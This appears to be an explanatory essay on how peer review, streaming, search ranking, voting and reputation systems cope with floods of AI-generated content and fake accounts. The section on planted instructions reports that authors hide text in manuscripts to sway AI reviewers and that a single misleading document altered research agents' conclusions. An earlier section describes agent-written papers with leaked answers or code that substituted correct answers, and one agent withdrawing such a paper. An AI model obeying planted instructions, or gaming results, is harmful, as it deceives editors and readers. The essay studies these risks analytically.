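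AI can also comment on the review instead of the paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a randomised trial at a machine-learning conference in which reviewers who received such feedback changed their reports. This shows that reviewers respond to the feedback, but not that the conference accepted better papers.

Using AI as a reviewer also weakens anonymity. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 46% of recent preprints from the text alone, and identified the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous ICML reviews from 2020. Removing the names from a manuscript therefore may not stop a model from favouring famous authors. A junior researcher may hesitate to criticise a senior one in a report that a chatbot could trace to its writer.

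### A journal run by agents

The most thorough test of machine reviewing comes from the experiment with 936 AI agents described earlier (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). In the experiment's final week, one laboratory's agents founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in computing fees, or under four cents each.

At first, the referees read only the text of each paper. They objected to 11 of 16 flawed drafts and to almost as many corrected ones (10 of 16), because the corrected drafts openly described the weakness. An objection therefore multiplied the odds that a draft was flawed by only 11/10, which is almost no information. The samples are small, but the agent editor also saw the problem and wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

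The referees then ran out of computing credit. While they were offline, the editor read the code behind three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the right answer. After seeing the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

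A guest editor tested the referees' criticisms in a similar way, by turning 276 of them into scripts and running them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 minor ones.

This journal's papers were unusually easy to check by machine. Most were experiments on small language models, with the code and data attached, so an agent could rerun them in minutes. A referee cannot rerun a study based on two years of interviews in the same way.

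### Planted instructions and shared mistakes

An AI reviewer processes all the text in a file, including text a person would not see. Authors can hide instructions asking for a favourable review, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that such text can change the result. In a related test, a single misleading document changed the conclusions of research agents in about half the cases. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) raises the same concern. A journal can reduce the risk by giving the model only what is visible on the printed page, but authors can still learn which visible phrases lead to better reviews.

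Shared mistakes may do more damage, and they can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of missing a flaw. If they work independently, all three miss it one time in eight. If all three paste the paper into the same chatbot, and it gives much the same answer each time, they all miss it about half the time. The editor sees three matching reports and has no reason to suspect that they came from the same chatbot.

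The same thing can happen across journals. If each of three journals independently refuses a good paper one time in five, all three refuse it less than 1% of the time. If they rely on the same model, all three refuse it one time in five. A shared model also makes resubmitting a weak paper less useful, because the model will refuse it again. But the author can run the model before submitting and revise the paper until it passes, and it will then pass at all three journals.

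Using different models avoids this, but they disagree widely. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, a newsletter on AI in research, cites a preprint in which recommendations on the same papers varied sixfold between models. *Research Analysis*, a study of three AI reviewers that scored papers out of six, found averages of 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2. On 49% of the papers, the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. An editor can correct for a model that is always harsh more easily than for models that rank the papers differently.

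### Checking facts and judging importance

Machines are already taking over much of the checking. In the agents' experiment, a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from, and audits reproduced every main finding they tested. Programs can confirm that a cited paper exists and that code does what the methods section describes. *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (Nature, 2026) reports that agents are also finding decades-old errors in papers and reference databases. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal mathematical proof, which leaves people to check that the formal statement matches the author's claim in words.

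All of this depends on authors supplying code or data to check, so a journal that accepts papers without them is left with text-only referees. Interpretation is also weak even when the numbers are right. Of 552 agent abstracts that reported no significant result, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed.

*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, distinguishes integrity checks, such as those for plagiarism and fake citations, from checks that stand in for scientific quality, such as whether a study was preregistered or its result is statistically significant. Few people mind if researchers respond to the first kind by getting their citations right. The second kind pushes researchers towards whatever the AI reviewer can measure and away from exploratory work or better theory.

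Judging importance is harder still, partly because experts don't agree on it. Bichler and Gopal calculated how much of the variation in ICLR reviewers' scores came from differences between papers rather than between reviewers of the same paper. In 2024 it was 19% for contribution and 16% for soundness. Reviewers in the Discovery Stack pilot had agreed more about soundness, but the ICLR reviewers did not. Reviewers' scores are therefore very noisy examples for training a model to recognise important papers.

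A model that misjudges importance can also harm a journal while speeding it up. The journal in the last section accepts 100 good papers, 30 trivial ones and 10 wrong ones. If a program removes two-thirds of the trivial papers before review, and mistakenly removes a tenth of the good ones, the good share of accepted papers rises from 71% to 82%. But if reviewers were already rejecting the trivial papers, the same program leaves 90 good papers and 10 wrong ones, and the share falls slightly, from 91% to 90%. In both cases the queue gets shorter and the journal loses ten good papers. Bichler and Gopal show that such a program improves credibility only if it removes a larger share of the bad papers that would have been accepted than of the good ones.

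Two Gemini models rated human papers only 0.39 points higher than AI agents' studies for novelty and 0.30 points higher for significance on a ten-point scale. A comparison of studies on how models keep learning without forgetting found a much larger difference. In that comparison, 90% of the human papers, all accepted by major conferences, introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies.

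At a conference for papers written by AI, AI reviewers cut 315 submissions to 80, and people then helped choose the final 48, according to Smithsonian Magazine. One expert told Science News, in *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, that the papers she saw were technically correct "but they were neither interesting nor important". Yet one of the three winning papers began as an idea that ChatGPT proposed.

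Bichler and Gopal argue that a journal's judgement differs from an AI's because a research community sets the criteria and particular people answer for the decision. Their argument does not assume that people judge importance more accurately than AI. If they are right, the community would still have to decide what it wants models to look for, even if the models improved.

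## Ranking by links, clicks and votes

A flood of content does an open site little harm if hardly anyone sees that content, as with the junk recipes on page ninety. Exposure, meaning how often people see or hear an item, matters more than the size of the archive.

### Half the uploads, a few plays in a hundred

In early 2025, the French music streaming service Deezer began running a program that detects songs made entirely by AI. The program found 10,000 a day that January and over 50,000 a day by November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Later figures are in Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* (January 2026) and *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* (April), and in a company announcement from October, Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

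| | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | over 65,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Deezer estimates that up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that programs probably played them, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. AI tracks get 1% to 3% of all plays, so at that rate real listeners' plays of AI tracks make up 0.15% to 0.45% of the total. In November the estimate of the fraudulent part was 70%, which implies that real listening to AI tracks was about 0.15% of all plays then. AI tracks' share of plays has grown faster than their share of uploads, but much of that growth may also be fake.

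The fake plays are an attempt to take money from other musicians. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of all plays (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). If a service has €1 million to share out and counts 100 million plays, someone who adds 100,000 fake plays collects about €1,000 that would otherwise have gone to other artists. The service would probably notice if all those plays went to one unknown song, but it might not if 1,000 songs got 100 plays each, and AI makes it easy to produce that many songs. Deezer doesn't pay for plays that it identifies as fraudulent. On the figures above, AI tracks receive only between a tenth and a third of all the fake plays on Deezer.

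Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. By August 2026 it had done this to more than 42 million tracks. Listeners can still find and play them through search, though Deezer has promised a switch by the end of 2026 that will remove them from search results too. In July, Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (2026) and PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported that Deezer would delete AI tracks boosted with fake plays, as well as those that nobody had played for months (six, according to PCWPlus). But the October announcement still listed removing content among "potential future actions", so it is unclear how far the deletions have gone.

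It is also unclear how much of the low listening is due to the policy. A new song competes with decades of older music, and most new songs by people get few plays too. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with human tracks uploaded in the same month, but Deezer's announcements do not include one.

Some AI music reaches listeners without their noticing. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey across eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Even a small share of AI tracks could produce the 57% figure, because people save a lot of songs. If AI tracks were scattered at random and made up one song in 600, 57% of 500-song libraries would contain at least one.

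In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people who heard two AI songs and one human song could not tell which was which. The low exposure therefore depends on the detector, and any AI song it misses counts as human in all these figures. The policy also keeps good AI songs out of the recommendations along with the bad ones.

### Links as votes

Most open systems rank items by what people do with them, such as playing them, linking to them or voting for them, rather than by their origin. This works only while those actions come from people acting sincerely.

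Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, used links in this way in 1998. Their method, PageRank, treats a link from one web page to another as a vote for the second page. A vote counts for more if the page casting it has a high score itself, and for less if that page links to many others. The score of page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + ... + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)].

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C is the number of links on each of them, and d is usually 0.85. Every page gets 0.15, plus 85% of the score that the pages linking to it pass on. Each score depends on other scores, so a computer gives every page a starting score and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In this version of the formula, the average score is 1, provided every page links to something.

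Suppose 20 average pages, each with ten links, link to a good recipe site. The site scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 20 × 1/10, or 1.85. A spammer's shop can beat this score with a *link farm*, a set of pages created only to link to the shop. Nobody links to the farm pages, so each scores 0.15 and passes 0.1275 to the shop. Fourteen of them lift the shop to 1.94. The shop scores even higher if it links back to the farm pages, because the score it passes to them then returns to it.

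| Pages in the farm | Shop's score if it links elsewhere | Shop's score if it links back to the farm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 12.9 | 46.5 |
| 1,000 | 127.7 | 460 |

The farm works because the formula gives every new page a small score, and the page's owner decides where most of it goes. It doesn't matter whether anyone ever visits the farm pages. Search engines fought link farms for years, partly by looking for pages with copied or garbled text and for groups of sites that mostly link to one another. Language models weaken the first clue, as they do with email spam, because they can word every page differently. A flood can therefore supply voters as well as content. (The same trick with user accounts is a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many.)

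### A hand-picked starting point

Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed TrustRank as a remedy in 2004. It uses almost the same formula as PageRank, but only a small set of pages that people have checked, called the seed, gets a starting score. Every other page starts with nothing and can gain trust only through a chain of links that begins in the seed. The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

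In the example, the shop and the spammer's farm of 1,000 pages now both have a score of zero. If somebody slips a link to the shop into a trusted page that scores 1 and has ten links, the shop gets 0.085. Passing that score back and forth between the shop and the farm raises it to about 0.31, whether the farm has 100 pages or a million. A link farm can multiply the score it receives from trusted pages by at most 3.6, and it stays at zero if it receives none.

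TrustRank needs very little manual checking. In an experiment on about 31 million websites, the researchers examined 1,250 candidates and chose 178 as the seed, favouring sites clearly controlled by an identifiable institution, such as a university, government body or company. This small seed was enough to push spam out of a large part of the ranking. Anyone could still publish a website, but the few people who chose the seed decided where trust began. They acted as gatekeepers within an open filter, choosing which sites' votes counted rather than what the public could see.

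A site that no trusted page links to, directly or through others, gets the same score as spam, however good it is. Spammers no longer gain much by making more pages, so they try to get links from trusted pages. They can buy a link, break into a trusted site, or buy a respected site's web address after its owner lets it lapse.

### A year of product searches

Google now combines links with many other signals and does not publish their weights, so outsiders have to judge its ranking by the results. The most detailed attempt to do this examined searches for product recommendations, which attract spammers because a site can earn a commission when a reader buys something through its affiliate links.

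In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) searched for the "best" product in each of 7,392 categories, from "best headphones" to "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage (which passes on Google's results) once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on a research engine that searches a fixed collection of 200 million web pages and ranks them only by matching words.

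Affiliate links appeared on 29% of Google's results, 41% of DuckDuckGo's and 42% of Bing's, compared with 18% of the simple engine's and 2.35% of pages in the collection as a whole. The large gap between the commercial engines and the collection mostly reflects the queries, since over half of those engines' results were reviews, compared with only 7% of the collection's pages. The gap between the commercial engines and the simple one is more informative. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that spammers design their pages to suit the big engines, which leaves an obscure one relatively clean.

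Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average, and their wording was more repetitive. The researchers sorted the most common sites by hand. Of the 45 in Google's results, they classed four as spam and seven as "review farms", which produce low-effort recommendations in bulk. Only one seriously tested products. They judged 19 of DuckDuckGo's 62 to be spam.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during that year. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of a change, and the heaviest use of affiliate links fell, then crept up again until the next change. Review farms were more persistent, and some disappeared but later came back. Bing cut the heaviest use of affiliate links by almost 70% between February and August 2023. By the end, all three engines carried less affiliate spam than at their worst, but the vocabulary of the pages they returned had become steadily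 less varied.

This pattern makes sense if spammers can replace a site easily. Suppose a site earns $50 a day while it ranks well, and Google removes it after three weeks. It has earned about $1,000, so building another is profitable if the work costs less than that. If AI cuts the cost to $50, a site that lasts two days makes a profit. To deter such sites, Google would have to find them within a day, so a change every five weeks would be too slow.

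Google replied that the study looked narrowly at product reviews, which do not represent the billions of searches it handles every day. It also pointed out that the study found Google improving and doing better than its rivals. Both points are fair. Spam is most profitable in searches for product reviews, so the results reveal little about searches for a train timetable or a medical symptom. The measures are also indirect, since a careful product tester may earn commissions too, and repetitive wording does not make a review wrong. But the narrow sample is well suited to studying how an open filter performs when people have a strong reason to beat it. The data end in September 2023, when AI text was still much less common online than it is now.

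### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

In March 2024, Google replaced its spam rule against text generated automatically to manipulate rankings. The new rule forbids "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help readers. It applies whether software, people or both wrote the pages. Google's rule would in principle allow a useful page that AI wrote, whereas Deezer's policy depends only on where a song came from.

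A page's purpose is harder to detect than its origin, though. A site with 50,000 machine-translated pages of bus times may be helping travellers or collecting clicks, and the pages could look the same either way. Google has to infer the purpose from signs such as how many pages appeared at once and how little they add to what other sites offer.

The same announcement addressed two tricks that Bevendorff and colleagues had seen. Some of their spam sites had probably been respectable before somebody bought or hijacked them, and Google's new rules forbid buying expired domains to exploit their old reputation. The researchers also found that the sites newly entering the top 30 were most often magazines with a weak review section on the side. Google's third rule covers outside material that a site hosts to exploit the site's good reputation, and some publishers have since complained to regulators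 about the rule.

Google expected these changes to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and in April 2024 it reported a 45% cut. Both figures are based on Google's own measure of quality.

### AI text among new pages and top results

Outsiders, mostly companies that advise websites on how to rank higher, have since tried to measure how much AI text gets through. Their results disagree, largely because they count different things.

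Graphite, one such company, ran an AI-text detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and 2025. By late 2024, about half of new articles were mostly AI-written, and the share then levelled off. But only 14% of the articles in Google's results were mostly AI-written, and those tended to rank lower. If equal numbers of human and AI articles are published, a human article seems to be about six times as likely to appear in the results.

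That overstates the effect, because search results also include articles published before ChatGPT. If 60 of every 100 ranked articles are that old, then 14 of the remaining 40 are AI-written, and a recent human-written article is only about twice as likely to rank as a recent AI-written one.

Ahrefs, which sells software for analysing search rankings, found no such advantage. It checked 900,000 new pages from April 2025 and found some AI text in 74% of them, though only 2.5% were entirely machine-written. It then checked 600,000 pages from the top 20 results for 100,000 searches. Of those, 86.5% contained some AI text and 4.6% were entirely machine-written, and the amount of AI text was almost unrelated to a page's position.

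Ahrefs counted pages with any trace of AI, including those whose writers used a chatbot to fix a paragraph, while Graphite counted only articles that were mostly AI-written. Both results can be right if Google's ranking keeps out many quickly produced articles but does nothing against AI-assisted writing, which is what its rule intends. That doesn't explain why Ahrefs found entirely machine-written pages at least as common among top results as among new pages, though those numbers are small and the two companies used different detectors. Neither company measured the quality of the pages.

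### Do newer search engines prefer machine-written text?

Older search engines look for pages that contain the query's words. Neural ones use a trained model to turn the query and each page into lists of numbers, then look for pages whose numbers are close to the query's. A search for "car won't start" can find a page about flat batteries that never uses those words.

In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues tested whether this favours AI text. They had language models rewrite human-written passages while keeping their meaning, then put both versions in the same collection. The neural engines tended to rank the rewritten version above the original, while engines that matched words leaned slightly towards the human version. The researchers suggested that neural engines respond to the smoothness of machine text because the engines are built on the same kind of model that produces it.

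Later work supports part of this explanation. Haoyu Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that neural engines give higher scores to text that is more predictable to a language model, even when the meaning is the same. They reduced the bias by estimating how much of a page's score came from predictability and subtracting it. In a benchmark covering 16 datasets, Dai's group found that the neural engines that were better at finding relevant passages also tended to be more biased towards machine text.

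But Wei Huang and colleagues, also in 2025, disputed the finding about engines that match words. They found that these engines had no built-in preference for human or machine text, and ranked text higher when its word proportions were closer to the query's. An apparent preference for human text in one test may therefore come from how people phrased the queries in it.

If the effect carried over to the web, every author would gain by running a page through a chatbot before publishing it, even though this would give readers no new information. Ahrefs found a near-zero relation, which suggests that the effect is small in Google's live results, where many other signals affect the order. It could matter more in a company's internal search or in a chatbot that looks up documents before answering, where results may be ranked only by similarity of meaning.

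### Digg

Votes are easier to forge than links, because a voter only needs an account. Digg, founded in 2004, was one of the first big sites to rank news by votes. Users posted links, and others could "digg" a link to move it up or "bury" it to move it down. According to 9to5Mac's *You can preview the new, new Digg after its takeover by bots*, widespread manipulation contributed to the site's decline, along with an unpopular redesign in 2010 and competition from Facebook. The owners sold it in parts within two years of the redesign.

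Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, bought the site back in 2025 with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of its rival Reddit. They knew that bots, automated accounts that act like people, would be a problem. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* reports that the company planned to combine several signs that a user was genuine and, in some communities, to ask members to prove they owned the product under discussion.

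Digg opened to the public on 14 January 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, later wrote that automated accounts arrived within hours. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside companies' software, but Mezzell said that "none of it was enough". He wrote that the site had lost its foundation because nobody could trust that the votes and comments were real. Digg closed two months after opening and laid off many of its staff. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) reported the closure on 13 March.

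The bots may have come so quickly because, as Mezzell reported, spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. In TrustRank's terms, Digg was a trusted site where any stranger could add a link. Its small size also made its votes easier to manipulate. If 200 people look at a new post and one in ten votes for it, 25 fake accounts can outvote them. If 20,000 people look at it, a spammer needs more than 2,000 accounts. Small sites usually have some protection because they have few readers, which leaves spammers little to gain. But a spammer seeking a higher Google ranking didn't need Digg's readers, so Digg was as attractive as a much bigger site and easier to manipulate.

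Voting may still work elsewhere, because few sites start, as Digg did, with almost no regular users and a web address that spammers have wanted for years. Digg also had problems besides bots. In a post on X quoted by the Daily Dot, the company said it had not yet found "the right product-market fit", which usually means that too few people want the product. Nearly everything known about the bots comes from the company, which did not say what share of the votes was fake, and blaming bots is easier than admitting that real users lost interest. The case is better evidence of how hard fake votes are to detect, because Digg expected bots, prepared for them and banned them in large numbers, and its managers still could not tell which votes to count.

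Digg came back in May in a different form. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that the new site follows about 1,000 people in AI research, investment and media, whom it picked using data from X on who follows whom. Sam Altman of OpenAI heads the list, followed by Elon Musk and well-known researchers. The site ranks news by what these people pay attention to. Rose, now chief executive, plans to add other topics later.

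The new Digg uses the idea behind TrustRank, with 1,000 people as the seed instead of 178 websites. Bot accounts have no vote, however many there are. According to Engadget, Rose has not explained how Digg will keep bots out this time, but they matter less if Digg doesn't count their activity. A spammer could still try to get one of the 1,000 people to see a post and reply to it.

The list has other problems. Altman and Musk run companies whose products are often in the news, so they have reason to draw attention to that news, much as an affiliate site has reason to praise what it links to. The list was also fairly easy to choose because the best-known people in AI talk to one another on X, and Digg may find it harder to name a thousand such people for gardening or local politics. Somebody with an important result but no contacts now needs one of the thousand to notice it, whereas in January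 a few dozen strangers could have voted it to the top.

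## Identity and reputation

The relaunched Digg first gave every account a vote, and later counted only the attention of about a thousand people it had picked. Many open sites do something in between, letting anyone join but weighting each account's votes by its *reputation*, a score or standing built from past conduct. A reputation system has to cope with people who open hundreds of accounts and have them praise one another. AI makes these accounts harder to spot, as it does spam and link farms.

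### How a site can tell two people apart

A site can learn about an unfamiliar account by consulting an authority that checks who people are, running its own tests, or relying on accounts it already accepts. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur examined all three methods for computer networks and concluded that only the authority works reliably at large scale.

A test can show that two accounts belong to two people only if one person could not pass it twice. Suppose a site requires a solved puzzle for each new account, and the slowest honest member's phone takes a minute to solve one. Someone with 500 times as much computing power can open 500 accounts in that minute. Unless everyone has to take the test in the same minute, even one machine can keep solving puzzles and open accounts without limit.

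Vouching has a similar weakness. If a site accepts anyone whom three existing members vouch for, a person who gets three accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Requiring ten vouchers makes this harder, but Douceur points out that a larger system is also likely to contain more dishonest members.

Many site operators depend on an authority without noticing it. A forum that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies to make numbers scarce, so it loses its protection wherever numbers are nearly free. Douceur's example was a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses. A change to the address system, planned for unrelated reasons, would have removed much of the network's protection.

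### Why a rule that treats all accounts alike must fail

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* formula can discount the fake accounts on a site that lets everyone in. A formula is symmetric if an account's score depends only on the pattern of who rated whom and not on which account it is. Ordinary PageRank, which gives every page the same small starting score, is symmetric.

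In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network. Suppose a site has 500 members, and Dora has the highest score. The attacker opens 500 accounts and has them rate one another exactly as the real members do, so one fake account has the same ratings from other fakes as Dora has from real members. A symmetric formula uses only the pattern of ratings, so it must give that account the same score as Dora, and the attacker, who may have ranked last, now owns an account tied for first.

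The attacker often needs far fewer accounts than that. Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule is safe even against someone limited to one extra account. With PageRank, a page can often raise its score three- or fourfold by exchanging links with a single partner and linking to nothing else, according to Hopcroft and Sheldon's *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (2008).

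The copying trick fails if the formula starts from a hand-picked list, as TrustRank does. A list that includes the real Dora does not include the false one, so the copied network has no source of trust.

### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied this idea to file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers and some files were decoys. The algorithm scores people instead of files because a cheat can make an almost unlimited number of bad files.

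Each account rates the others by its good experiences with them minus its bad ones, and any total below zero counts as zero. Let c₁ⱼ be the share of account 1's positive ratings that goes to account j, c₂ⱼ the share of account 2's, and so on. The trust score of account j is

tⱼ = (1 − a)(c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + ... + cₙⱼtₙ) + a·pⱼ.

Here p divides a total of 1 among the trusted starting accounts and is zero for all others, and a is the weight given to p. The scores add to 1. A computer finds them by starting from p and repeating the calculation, as with PageRank.

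In an example with three accounts, Ann, Ben and Cal, a = 0.2 and Ann is the only trusted one. Ann gives three-quarters of her ratings to Ben and a quarter to Cal. Ben rates only Ann, and Cal rates only Ben. Ann starts with a score of 1. After one round, Ann has 0.20, Ben has 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 and Cal has 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. After two rounds they have 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04, and the scores settle at 0.51, 0.39 and 0.10.

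Now suppose Cal stops rating Ben and opens 997 fake accounts, which rate only Cal while Cal rates only them.

| | No fakes, Ann trusted | 997 fakes, Ann trusted | 997 fakes, all accounts start equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.51 | 0.38 | under 0.001 |
| Ben | 0.39 | 0.23 | under 0.001 |
| Cal | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| All the fakes together | – | 0.17 | 0.55 |

When every account starts with equal trust, Cal's group takes over the site, much as a link farm does under PageRank. When only Ann is trusted, the group gets a total of 0.38 no matter how many fake accounts it has, because the total depends on the trust that comes in from outside, as in TrustRank. The total is at most that inflow divided by a, which here is five times the inflow.

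Cal still doubles his own score by keeping trust circulating among the fakes. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) found the same in a simulated marketplace, where attackers with 50 fakes more than doubled their EigenTrust scores. In earlier simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, only about 10% of downloads were bad even when up to 70% of accounts were malicious. However, those attackers acted separately. Kamvar and colleagues also tested organised groups, but Traupman considered those groups badly designed.

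Hopcroft and Sheldon closed this gap by scoring accounts differently. In their method, an imaginary visitor starts at a trusted account and keeps moving to accounts that the current one has rated, with a fixed chance of starting again at each step. An account's score is the probability that the visitor reaches it before restarting. Cal's ratings only affect where the visitor goes after reaching him, so he can't raise his own score, which is 0.38 in the example with or without fake accounts. He can lower Ben's score from 0.76 to 0.60 by no longer rating him, but this only removes the increase that his rating had given Ben.

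Even a rule that prevents fakes from outscoring their maker may not protect a vote. Loiseau describes PathRank, which ranks accounts by their shortest chain of ratings from a trusted account. Every chain to the fakes passes through their maker, so they always rank below him. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that a thousand fakes can each score a little less than their maker and together gain a great deal. For weighted voting, a cap on the group's total score, as in EigenTrust, is more useful than a limit on each fake.

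### What newcomers pay

As in TrustRank, an honest newcomer with no link to a trusted member scores zero. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserved 10% of download choices for accounts that score zero. If ten newcomers offer a file, each has a 1% chance of being chosen. If 990 fake accounts also offer it, each newcomer's chance drops to 0.01%, and the fake accounts get 99% of the reserved choices.

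Established accounts also tend to pull ahead of equally good ones. In one simulation, 20 honest accounts offered files and everyone downloaded from the account with the highest score. One account supplied nearly every file it could, but which account it was changed from run to run, so its lead was largely luck. When downloaders instead chose at random, with odds proportional to the scores, the top account's share fell to about 8%. Traupman adds that the scores grow with experience more than with honesty, so a trader with 100 good deals and 40 bad ones can outscore one with 10 good deals and no bad ones.

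The trusted accounts have the most power. In Traupman's tests, fake accounts created by a trusted account scored nine times as high, on average, as those created by others. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few trusted accounts, such as those of the network's designers. This makes corruption less likely but leaves most people several steps from a trusted account.

Eric Friedman, the co-author of the impossibility proof, and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that newcomers would have a hard time even without a formula. Suppose strangers trade in pairs. If both are honest, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gains. When everyone knows everyone's record and shuns cheats, cheating once gains an extra 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, so people stay honest if they value the next round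 at least half as much as this one. When 101 people remember only their own dealings, a cheat rarely meets the same victim again, so people stay honest only if they value the next round over 99% as much as this one.

Free accounts undo the benefit of shared records. A cheat can drop the old account after each round and return as a stranger, which Loiseau calls whitewashing, and earn 2 every time. Established members can discourage this by cheating each newcomer once, so that a new account begins with a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1. Changing accounts then means giving up 2 in the next round to gain 1 in this one, so it is seldom worth doing.

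Friedman and Resnick proved that, when people can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes, no arrangement sustains much more cooperation than one in which all newcomers, including honest ones, accept poor treatment until they have built a reputation. An entry fee slightly above 1, in the model's payoff units, would also deter cheats and would let people trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out those who gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick also propose free accounts that can't be replaced, so that a cheat can't come back under a new name.

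### Email, where the theory has been in use for decades

The spam filters described earlier judge what a message contains. Mail servers also judge who sent it, and they use several tools for this:

- A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses or domains that have sent spam, which servers check before they accept a message.
- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
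- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which receivers check against a key that the signing domain publishes.
- DMARC lets the owner of the domain in the visible "From" line tell receivers what to do with a message when neither SPF nor DKIM confirms that domain.

Before these checks, anyone could put a bank's address in the "From" line. Now, if the bank publishes a strict DMARC policy and the receiving server follows it, a forged message goes to the junk folder or never arrives. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring all three checks from bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google later reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users.

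Authentication proves which domain sent a message, but a spammer can register a domain that looks like a bank's and pass every check. Mail providers therefore track the reputation of each domain and internet address, based partly on how often recipients report its messages as spam. Google tells bulk senders to keep that rate below 0.3%.

The protection depends on how much a new identity costs and how quickly it gets a bad reputation. Suppose a domain costs $10 and a spammer can send 20,000 messages from it before filters start blocking it. Sending a million messages takes 50 domains, which cost $500. If each sale earns $40, as in the earlier example, the spammer breaks even when one recipient in 80,000 buys, instead of one in two million. If providers let a new domain send only 1,000 messages before they have seen how recipients react, the spammer needs 1,000 domains, which cost $10,000,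 and breaks even only when one recipient in 4,000 buys.

Limits on new domains also slow down honest newcomers. If a new company sends a newsletter to 50,000 customers on its first day, most of the copies may go to junk folders. Companies usually "warm up" a domain by sending small batches for several weeks until email providers trust it.

A hijacked account lets an attacker avoid the distrust that newcomers face. When somebody steals a university lecturer's password and sends fraudulent messages from the account, the signature is valid and the domain has years of good conduct. Filtering by reputation protects recipients from strangers, but it also makes reputable accounts more valuable to steal.

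Mail providers don't publish how they calculate these scores, and a few providers handle most people's inboxes. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) observes that many reputation systems are safe only because their operators keep the algorithm secret, avoid high stakes, or have other information that identifies bad users. He compares this to cryptography before it became a science, and proposes a system with a provable guarantee.

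### Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. The system doesn't depend on a list of trusted people or on secrecy. X publishes the code and the ratings, so anyone can repeat the scoring calculation.

A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. Instead, X fits a model that predicts each rating as

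μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

The average rating is μ. The rater effect, iᵤ, is high for people who call most notes helpful. The note effect, iₙ, is how helpful people find the note after allowing for the other terms. The last term is the viewpoint match, which is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The model infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without data on anyone's politics. The fitting penalises large note effects more heavily than large viewpoint terms, so the model attributes approval to shared views wherever it can. A note generally needs a note effect of at least 0.40 to appear under the post.

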